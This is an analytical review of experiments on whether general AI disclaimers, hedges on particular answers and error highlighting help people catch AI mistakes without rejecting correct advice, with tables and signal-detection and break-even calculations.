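There is some evidence that people overlook disclaimers, but it is weak. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its answers. No student mentioned the reminder in their written comments afterwards, but they may have read it and not thought it worth mentioning.

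Asking people directly doesn't work well either. In *The Transparency Trap*, 52 respondents read short advisory texts and rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 for a disclaimer in small type, 3.40 for one in bold, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect, and because respondents reported moderate influence even from a disclaimer that wasn't there, their ratings are not a reliable guide to what they noticed. The paper's inference of "banner blindness" from the texts about AI rests on a difference of 0.01 points.

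People who understand a disclaimer can still disagree about what it is for. Bickmore (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, interviewed 32 people who had asked four simulated voice assistants about medicines. Two of the assistants added that their information was not a substitute for a doctor's advice. One participant called this "Cover Yourself", which treats it as legal protection for the company and not as information about the medicine. Another said the extra words made the answer more confusing.

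It is reasonable to read general disclaimers as legal protection, though the protection may be weak. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* discusses this case and also points out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same system as reliable.

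Most warnings probably fail on relevance. The review describes *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the misinformation they then read. Ibrahim and colleagues got a similar result with their banner about flattering chatbots.

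Knowing roughly how often a system is wrong may not help people recognise an error. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Some students first read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about accuracy. The students who read nothing followed the wrong recommendations most often, yet they afterwards estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at an average of 22% against a true rate of 17%.

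Finally, a reviewer who is convinced that the AI may be wrong still needs a way to check its work and a reason to do so. A disclaimer such as "Check important info" doesn't make checking any easier. Several students in the classroom study asked for citations or links to course material so that they could verify the tutor's answers. One student wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

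### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something that recurs without consequence. A reviewer who sees the same disclaimer under 500 answers, most of them fine, learns that it doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Because the reviewer is right about this, habituation is hard to fix with a brighter colour or a larger font.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI disclaimers lose their effect with repetition, because experiments are short. Some of Bickmore's participants expected to stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time, as hospital alarms do when they keep sounding for no reason, but their experiment took people about ten minutes.

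Over such short periods, a warning may hold up quite well. Some of Vicente and Matute's students read once, before the first sample, that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and they stayed about as cautious as they began for all 60 decisions. Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its misleading recommendations more often in the second half of the assisted samples than in the first. Seeing the same warning in a footer at work every day for a year is very different, and none of these studies tested that.

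Bo and colleagues suggest making disclaimers less predictable by weaving them into the conversation, or showing them only when error rates are particularly high. Changing the wording may get people to notice a disclaimer again, but it would still appear under both right and wrong answers. Showing it selectively would make it informative, but it would then work more like a hedge on a particular answer.

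### How a warning can raise trust

A warning can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The central evidence predates chatbots. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Having that explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

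An unexplained error is alarming because it could mean the whole system is broken. When people know the cause, the error looks like one instance of a known flaw, so they can go on trusting the rest of the system's work. This trust is sometimes justified. For example, someone who knows that a detection aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can discount its alarms in shaded spots and accept the others, and should then catch more of its errors. But if people can't tell which answers the flaw affects, or if the aid is simply bad, the explanation makes them more forgiving of its mistakes without helping them catch more.

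If the preface to the supplier report included the sentence "I sometimes misread scanned tables," a reviewer who found the tenfold revenue error might check every other scanned table. The reviewer might instead accept the disclaimer as an explanation, correct the figure and approve the rest. Trust could be equally high in both cases, so only a count of the errors caught would show which had happened.

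The finding does not apply directly to "can make mistakes", which gives no reason for the mistakes. It applies better to disclaimers that give one, such as Bo and colleagues', which ended "as I may not have complete information about your context". The finding also doesn't show that explanations do more harm than good, since distrusting a reliable aid after a few errors is also a mistake, and the explanation corrected it.

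A warning might also raise trust by making the system, or the company behind it, seem honest. One of Bickmore's participants liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another thought the advice seemed more credible without one. Seventeen of the 32 preferred an assistant that gave the disclaimer, close to the 16 expected by chance.

*The Transparency Trap* calls this a "transparency paradox", but its evidence is weak. The claim rests on open-ended comments, like the one quoted earlier from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. If disclaimers generally had this effect, trust ratings should be higher with a disclaimer than without, but the paper reports no such difference. None of the experiments below found that a general disclaimer made people follow wrong advice significantly more often. Some people probably do trust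 an AI more when it admits its limits, but nobody has shown that this effect outweighs the caution a disclaimer creates in others.

### Wrong advice and right advice

A disclaimer that makes people reject wrong advice is useful only if they still accept right advice. Vicente and Matute report figures for both, as do Bo and colleagues. So does *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), which compared a neutral description of an AI with an instruction to stay sceptical.

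| Experiment | Wrong advice followed, without and with the warning | Right advice followed, without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples ("20% wrong" against no information) | 29% and 13% | 99% and 98% |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | 56% and 44% | 66% and 71% |
| Bo and colleagues, counting beans | 61% and 53% | 80% and 74% |
| Peters and Scharlau, sorting images | 46% and 44% | 86% and 85% |

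The change within each row is meaningful, but the rows are not comparable with one another. Bo and colleagues, for example, left out cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's.

The experiment with tissue samples gave the best result. Students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong followed far fewer of the misleading ones and did about as well as the others when the AI was right. Students who had read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct had an error rate of 20%. This was between the rates of the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and not significantly different from either. The difference between those two groups was significant only in the second half of the assisted samples.

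Vicente and Matute's second experiment used a general warning that the AI could make errors and be biased, which is closer to a chatbot's usual disclaimer than a warning that gives a percentage. This also reduced people's tendency to pick up the AI's bias. In the third experiment, the warning again gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who classified the samples on their own, even though the AI's mistakes were visible to anyone who looked.

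Bo and colleagues ran the most direct test of a chatbot disclaimer. They divided 400 people into four groups and gave everyone two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and two jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. A third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and the fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

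To summarise the results, they divided the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice that people followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and the other two interventions did not raise it significantly. In the bean task, none of the three raised it significantly.

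The disclaimer affected the two tasks differently in a signal detection analysis, where rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting right advice is a false alarm. Calculated from the percentages in the table, d′ (how well people told wrong advice from right) rose from 0.26 to 0.70 on the logic questions, while c (their reluctance to reject advice) barely moved, from 0.28 to 0.20. On the bean task, d′ stayed at about 0.57 and c fell from 0.56 to 0.36. The disclaimer apparently helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, but only made them more reluctant to accept the AI's advice about beans.

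This is a rough conversion from pooled percentages, and it depends on what counts as following the AI's estimate. The table counts people who moved more than halfway towards it. None of the changes in that row was significant, though people did give the advice less weight on average. If only a nearly complete switch counts, the disclaimer significantly increased rejection of wrong advice, from 68% to 79%. Use of right advice fell from 47% to 39%, but this change was not significant.

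There is good reason to be cautious about relying on the logic result alone. It comes from two questions and only just reached significance in a study that made many comparisons. The share of correct final answers also did not differ significantly between the groups.

However, the confidence ratings are consistent with the ratio. People who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence after following the AI's wrong advice on a logic question than after following its correct advice. No other group showed this difference.

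Peters and Scharlau's instruction to be cautious with an AI's advice had almost no effect. Their 131 participants either sorted abstract shapes by type or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this alone, then in a later session with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, but its accuracy fell to 45% in the middle of the session and then recovered. All participants read that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half also read that they should stay cautious, decide for themselves when to rely on it and treat their intuition as a useful sign of a mistake.

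Right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the other group. Wrong advice also harmed the sceptical group slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance. d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they caught the AI's errors. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the laboratory version with the abstract shapes, favoured the sceptical instruction. The online version with the same shapes had the opposite result.

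A standard footer warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. Students chose one diagnosis, then read feedback, labeled as ChatGPT's, in favor of the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the warning was displayed and 15.3% of the time when it wasn't.

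The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could not reduce it further. This is plausible, since they gave it about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research. But the estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise, and the data are compatible with it halving the odds that a student changed their diagnosis or more than doubling them. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so the study measured agreement with ChatGPT, not overreliance on it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it may reflect some extra thought that the agreement rate does not measure.

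Every answer from Bickmore's voice assistants was harmful in the situation described, so the experiment cannot distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to follow advice. People said they would contact a doctor or other professional after 19 of the 64 answers with a disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without. That is a large difference, and it matches the instruction in the disclaimer. But these were stated intentions, and across all conditions people still said they would follow the harmful advice 42% of the time. They said this more often when the assistant had first repeated their question accurately, although that shows only that it had heard the question correctly, not that its answer was right. In another study of medical chatbots, *But it sounded confident*, the effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied with the symptoms described.

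The classroom tutor often gave bad advice on a difficult question about databases, though it was not meant to. Students who saw the reminders lost an average of 0.05 of a mark when they revised their answers, while the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words against 22), perhaps because they were questioning its answers or explaining the problem more fully. Neither result shows what they would have done with good advice.

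### Showing people the limits beforehand

Operators can disclose much more than a footer does. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate 15 AI assessments of whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. Before starting, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

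The researchers compared people's case-by-case ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The demonstration group and the group without examples differed in how closely their ratings matched that performance on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers treat this as partial support for disclosing limitations. A questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no difference after the analysis controlled for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. The demonstration group also did not differ reliably from the group that saw one example of each kind, so the benefit may come from more information of any sort.

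Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from actual performance, and the introduction for about 3%. Part of that gap arises because the AI was more accurate in some sets than in others. A person who rated everything at 70% would be close to the actual performance with one set and far from it with another, even if they had noticed nothing about the AI's accuracy. In the raw trust ratings, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%. Participants did not have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study does not show whether the demonstration helped people catch errors.

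### When a disclaimer helps

The tasks differ most obviously in how much people can learn by looking again. People could look at a tissue sample again to see which colour predominated, and a logic question contains everything needed to test the AI's argument. In both tasks, the warning reduced overreliance without reducing the use of right advice. People estimating the number of beans in a jar couldn't see the ones in the middle, and when warned, they tended to discount right and wrong advice alike. The medical students had to choose between two defensible diagnoses with no way to settle the matter, and they already had little faith in ChatGPT. The warning had no measurable effect on them.

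This explanation comes from comparing a few tasks that differ in many other ways, and it fits the abstract shapes poorly, since people who had learned the rules could check those too. It does fit the limits of a general disclaimer. Because the same message appears under every output, it can prompt people to return to the evidence but doesn't show them where to look, so it should help only when they have the evidence at hand and can judge it. More specific information may help more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where an AI tends to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains.

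Most of these experiments also gave people an advantage that reviewers rarely have. Bo and colleagues' participants and the medical students committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. The reviewer of the supplier report starts from the AI's ten pages. If the reviewer has the accounts, a line about possible mistakes might be enough to make them check the revenue figure. If they can't access the cited source, the same line can only make them trust the whole report a little less, including the parts that are right.

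## Uncertainty attached to particular answers

A hedge, unlike a general disclaimer, can apply to some answers and not others. If hedges are well placed, even a reviewer who knows little about the subject can use them to decide which answers to check first.

If the AI in the earlier example hedged 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones, 65% of the hedged outputs would be wrong, compared with only 6.5% of the others. A reviewer who objected to every hedged output and accepted the rest unread would have a d′ of 1.96, higher than the baseline reviewer's 1.68. If the AI instead hedged half of the wrong outputs and half of the right ones, the same strategy would give a d′ of zero.

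Good hedging also makes the unhedged outputs more credible, and it should. Let π be the share of outputs that are wrong, q the share of wrong outputs that the AI hedges (its coverage) and p the share of right outputs that it hedges. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | no hedge) = π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

This is lower than π whenever q is higher than p. Relying on it is risky because the reviewer has to guess q and p. If the reviewer assumes the good hedging of the first case but the AI actually hedges at random, they will think an unhedged output has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 20%.

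### Hedges placed at random

Hedges can improve people's answers even when they don't indicate which of the AI's answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Half of these answers were wrong.

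One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
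|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which were not significant. In an exploratory analysis (last two columns), the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered one of these incorrectly had agreed with the AI. This overreliance fell from 67% without hedges to 52% with first-person hedges and 60% with impersonal ones. People did no worse when the AI was right. Even with hedges, they accepted the AI's errors far more often than people without the AI made the same mistakes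 (35%).

Since the hedges were random, the improvement must have come from what people did after reading them. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet more often when an answer was hedged. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, first-person hedges raised d′ (how well people told wrong answers from right ones) from about 0.76 to 1.24 and lowered c (their reluctance to reject an answer) from 0.82 to 0.67. The hedges seem to have worked as a disclaimer that people noticed, in a task where they could easily look up the evidence online.

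It is uncertain whether "I'm not sure" has an advantage over "It's not clear", because the groups that saw the two phrases did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the gap was larger with "It's not clear" (70.9% against 84.7%) than with "I'm not sure" (73.4% against 79.5%), where it was not significant.

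Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them warier of one answer. People's own explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), but impersonal hedges did not.

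This sort of caution could help, because people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to a UC Irvine summary (2025) of research led by its cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which also used hard medical questions, people got 65.7% right when they weren't shown the model's uncertainty and between 61.7% and 64.8% when they were, a difference that was not significant.

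### Hedges placed on the errors

Random hedges don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested the effect of hedges that give some indication of which answers are right. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can see the target pattern but not the AI's board. The 210 participants read the recordings from the person's side. For each of the AI's moves, they said whether they would let it stand, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece on only about 36% of the moves.

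Each participant saw one of five versions. The first had the AI's original message, which was often vague. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had picked. The third also added a hedge to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The researchers could do this only because they knew which moves were wrong. The fourth added the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. The fifth had the original message and a view of the board.

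| Version | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Description | 57.1% | 78.6% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description and researchers' hedges | 36.4% | 73.7% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Description and AI's own hedges | 50.2% | 60.1% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message and view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

(The values of d′ and c are rough conversions from the average percentages, counting every response except acceptance as an objection.)

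People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of what the AI had done helped a good deal, because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding the researchers' hedges helped further. Acceptance of the errors that the hedges marked fell significantly, from 59% with the description alone to 34%, while acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

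The AI's own hedges did much worse at marking wrong moves. The researchers asked the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

| Type of move | Accepted with description alone | Accepted with AI's own hedges |
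|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The fall on hedged errors was not significant (p = 0.22). The much larger fall on right moves that the AI hedged by mistake is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers present it as descriptive. It makes sense, though, because people had readily accepted those moves when the description matched the instruction, and a hedge gave them a reason to doubt what they could see was right.

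The overall acceptance rates imply that, in 100 moves with the same mix of right and wrong, people given the AI's own hedges would accept about four fewer wrong moves and reject about seven more right ones than people given the description alone. They were more suspicious (c fell from 0.49 to 0.13) and, on these estimates, worse at telling right moves from wrong ones, although that decline was not significant. The researchers' hedges lowered c by about the same amount but improved discrimination (d′ rose). The same words therefore either improved review or only made people more suspicious, depending on where they appeared.

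People did not enjoy the versions that helped them. On a five-point scale of how well the interaction had gone, the original message scored 3.89, the researchers' hedges 3.16 and the view of the board 3.09. A designer who went by user satisfaction would choose the version in which people accepted 78% of the errors. (The participants were judging recordings, so nothing happened as a result of their choices, and a live partner might have answered their questions.)

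### How many errors the hedges must cover

The third row of that table is the most troubling, because people accepted more of the errors that the AI failed to hedge. If this effect is real, hedging helps people catch the hedged errors but makes them miss more of the others, so the overall effect depends on the share of its errors that the AI hedges.

Let a be the fall in acceptance on hedged errors, and b the rise on unhedged ones, both in percentage points. The change in the share of all errors that people accept is

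−aq + b(1 − q)

which is zero when q = b/(a + b). Poelitz and colleagues put a at 15.8, and b is 6, so the break-even coverage is 6 ÷ 21.8, or about 28%. If the AI hedged 20% of its errors, people would accept 1.6 percentage points more of them than if it never hedged. If it hedged half, they would accept 4.9 points fewer.

The inputs are very uncertain. They come from 29 hedged errors and about 42 people in each group. The estimate of a is not significantly different from zero, and the paper includes no separate test of b. If a were 8 and b were 12, the break-even point would be 60%. If b were zero, any coverage would help. The 28% figure is therefore better used to illustrate the trade-off than as a product target. In the experiment, people with the AI's hedges accepted 6.9 points fewer errors overall than people with the description alone. That result is consistent with coverage above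 the break-even point, but it was not significant either.

The formula also treats b as fixed, but Bayes' rule suggests that it isn't. The more errors an AI hedges, the more a reader should trust its unhedged answers, so the remaining unhedged errors become more credible, though there are fewer of them. The formula also counts only errors, leaving out the correct answers that people reject because of a misplaced hedge, which were the larger loss in this experiment.

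### Whether unmarked errors gain credibility

That calculation depends on b being above zero, and the two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether it is. In Kim and colleagues' study, when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. These numbers come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that unhedged errors became more convincing. First-person hedges may even have made people more careful with them. Similarly, in Poelitz and colleagues' data, when the researchers placed the hedges, acceptance of the errors they left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%.

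A much older and more direct test, Vertanen and Kristensson's *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), used underlining instead of words. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on every mistake in the transcript. Half the time, the software underlined low-confidence words in red. People found 92% of the underlined errors, compared with 81% of low-confidence errors when nothing was underlined. When underlining was on, the rate for high-confidence errors, which were left unmarked, fell from 82% to 71%.

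That fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.085), which is unsurprising with 16 people. The gain and the loss were the same size, so the break-even coverage on these figures is 50%. Overall, people found 84% of errors with underlining and 81% without, which was not a significant difference. They also made slightly fewer wrong clicks with underlining, so they were not simply clicking on everything red.

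Underlining doubtful words does not seem to help people remove more errors from transcripts, even with newer speech software. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) found that the confidence scores of nine systems missed about half of the errors, and that about half of the words they flagged were correct. In its experiment, 36 people corrected transcripts while the audio played. When about 4% of the words were underlined, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined. Yet they removed about the same share of errors with underlining (48%) as without (47%).

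Vertanen and Kristensson's figures predict no net effect when about half of the errors are marked. The comparison between marked and unmarked errors doesn't establish that people neglected the unmarked ones, because the marked ones may have been easier to spot anyway. Kuhn and colleagues also warned participants that words without an underline could be wrong, which might have limited the harm.

The clearest evidence that unmarked errors gain credibility comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a headline has no warning, fact-checkers may have approved it or may never have looked at it. A reader who thinks it at all likely that they approved it should believe the headline a little more once other headlines carry warnings.

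In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, and one group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. The warning lowered perceived accuracy from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. For false headlines without a warning, perceived accuracy rose to 0.229, a tiny but statistically significant increase. About a fifth of those asked in the warning group said that headlines without a warning had been checked and verified.

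The second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. When no headlines had stamps, people would have shared 29.8% of the false ones. With stamps, they would have shared 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The instructions explained that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines and would leave true ones unstamped, so a missing stamp was evidence that a headline was true. People reasonably inferred this, which made them more willing to share the false headlines without stamps.

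The results can be put on one scale by treating each study's failure to object (accepting, missing or sharing something false) as the error.

| Study | Failure rate on marked errors, before and after | Failure rate on unmarked errors, before and after | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues, AI's own hedges | 57% to 41% | 56% to 62% | 28% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, researchers' hedges | 59% to 34% | 51% to 37% | None needed |
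| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | 67% to 48% | 67% to 56% | None needed |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges | 67% to 52% | 67% to 67% | About 1% |
| Vertanen and Kristensson, underlining | 19% to 8% | 18% to 29% | 50% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" stamps | 30% to 16% | 30% to 36% | 32% |

In every row, marking an error helped people reject it, but they rejected unmarked errors more often in some rows and less often in others. Perhaps it matters whether the marks look like the result of an inspection. A spellchecker's underline or a fact-checker's stamp suggests that the whole text has been checked, so unmarked passages appear to have passed. "I'm not sure" sounds more like a speaker's doubt, which people may carry over to the next answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Poelitz and colleagues used the same wording in both of their hedged versions and got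 opposite results. With so few moves in each category, one of those results could easily be due to chance.

In *QE4PE* (2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch, with or without highlights on words that might be wrong. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights fixed 16–20% more of these errors than translators without. The highlights covered most of the planted errors, and those based on the translation model's own uncertainty covered all 13, so the study provides little evidence about errors that highlights miss.

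The study suggests that skilled reviewers keep reading beyond the highlighted text. Different highlighting methods agreed on only 15–39% of the text they marked, but the translators' edits agreed on 73%. Most of the translators believed the highlights had not helped them find errors, although the planted errors showed that they had. Each combination of language and highlight type had only three translators, so individual habits may explain some of these results.

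### When the serious error is the unmarked one

So far, coverage has counted every error equally. Suppose the supplier report contains four errors: the wrong middle initial for a director, a founding date that is a year off, a badly rounded percentage and the tenfold error in revenue. The AI hedges the first three and states the revenue without a hedge. Its coverage is 75%, far above any break-even point in the table.

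Suppose, for illustration, that each small error costs $100 if the reviewer misses it and the revenue error costs $100,000. With Poelitz and colleagues' point estimates, the three hedges reduce the expected loss by about $47 (three times 15.8% of $100), but the reviewer's greater trust in the unhedged revenue figure adds $6,000 (6% of $100,000). The company is worse off even though the reviewer catches more errors than before. Weighted by cost, the hedges cover only 0.3% of the errors.

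Hedges on details can also take up a reviewer's limited checking time. They can make the AI look careful too, since a reader may assume that an AI that questions a middle initial would also have questioned the revenue if it were doubtful. No experiment here tested that inference, but the same inference benefited the unstamped headlines.

Some serious errors are likely to go unmarked. A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to generate an answer several times and see how much the versions differ. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that this estimate is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time. GPT-4.1 had a related problem in the puzzle task, where lookalike pieces caused many more errors but hardly raised its stated uncertainty.

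Hedging more often can make the hedges less useful. When Kuhn and colleagues raised their threshold so that 13–21% of the words were underlined, people were no longer significantly more likely to change an underlined error than one that wasn't underlined. An AI that hedges every sentence flags every error, but like a general disclaimer, this doesn't show people which sentences to check.

Pennycook and colleagues found a better remedy, at least for headlines. When they also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the unstamped ones lost their advantage, because readers could now see that nobody had checked them. In the supplier report, the AI could similarly write "I compared this figure with the 2025 accounts", "I am unsure of this date" or "I have not checked this". The reviewer would then know whether a claim without a hedge had been checked. This works only if the statements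 are true. The stamps came from independent fact-checkers, whereas an AI would be vouching for its own work, and falsely saying it had checked a figure would be worse than saying nothing.

Developers can remove doubtful passages instead of marking them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these approaches with 148 people who answered questions using AI-written text. Some saw the less factual parts highlighted. Others saw text with those parts removed or made vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the text more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer than when they were highlighted. That extra trust may be deserved if the remaining text is more accurate, but the study did not measure whether people caught errors. A vaguer sentence also gives a reviewer less to check.

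Experience could in principle teach reviewers how reliably a missing hedge indicates a correct answer. Some of the translators in *QE4PE* learned this quickly. They noticed errors that had not been highlighted, and reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". They could learn this because they read both languages and could see the errors for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an AI's advice only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

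## How much people verify, and what they overlook

Two reviewers might both reject a revenue figure in an AI-written supplier report, one because the accounts show a different number and the other because the AI sounded unsure. Only the first reviewer knows the correct figure and would have accepted it if the AI had reported it. Most of the studies so far recorded whether people accepted an answer, but telling these two reviewers apart requires a record of what they did before they decided.

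### Checking as a choice

Checking takes time, so people have to choose what to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of real conversations with chatbots, draw on research that treats looking for evidence as a choice weighed against time and effort. A simple version of that choice needs four quantities. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, s the chance that a check would expose the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

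p × s × L > C

Suppose a check costs $20 of the reviewer's time and catches 90% of errors. If an error in the revenue figure would cost $100,000, as assumed earlier, the figure is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1 in 4,500. An error in the director's middle initial would cost only $100, so the initial is worth checking only if that chance exceeds about 22%.

A self-described limitation can affect this choice in either direction. It raises p if the reader takes it as a warning. But the reader may also take it as a sign that the AI has checked its own work and reported the weak points, which lowers p for everything else. A specific statement, such as "I could not open two of the filings", also lowers C.

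On these figures, a reviewer who reasoned this way would check the revenue even without a warning, and the warning would matter only for borderline claims like the middle initial. But real reviewers may skip the revenue because it doesn't occur to them that it could be wrong, and then a reminder could matter a lot.

People may not revise their estimate of an AI's error rate very much, even after seeing errors for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each successful diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to fail as often for them as it had in the examples, their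 expected reward per diagram would have dropped by 20 cents, from 45 to 25, but the bids dropped by only six. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, not checking, and people's doubts about their own prompts may have lowered every bid. Still, a warning that mistakes are possible gives a reader much less information than a count of the failures.

### Opening the sources

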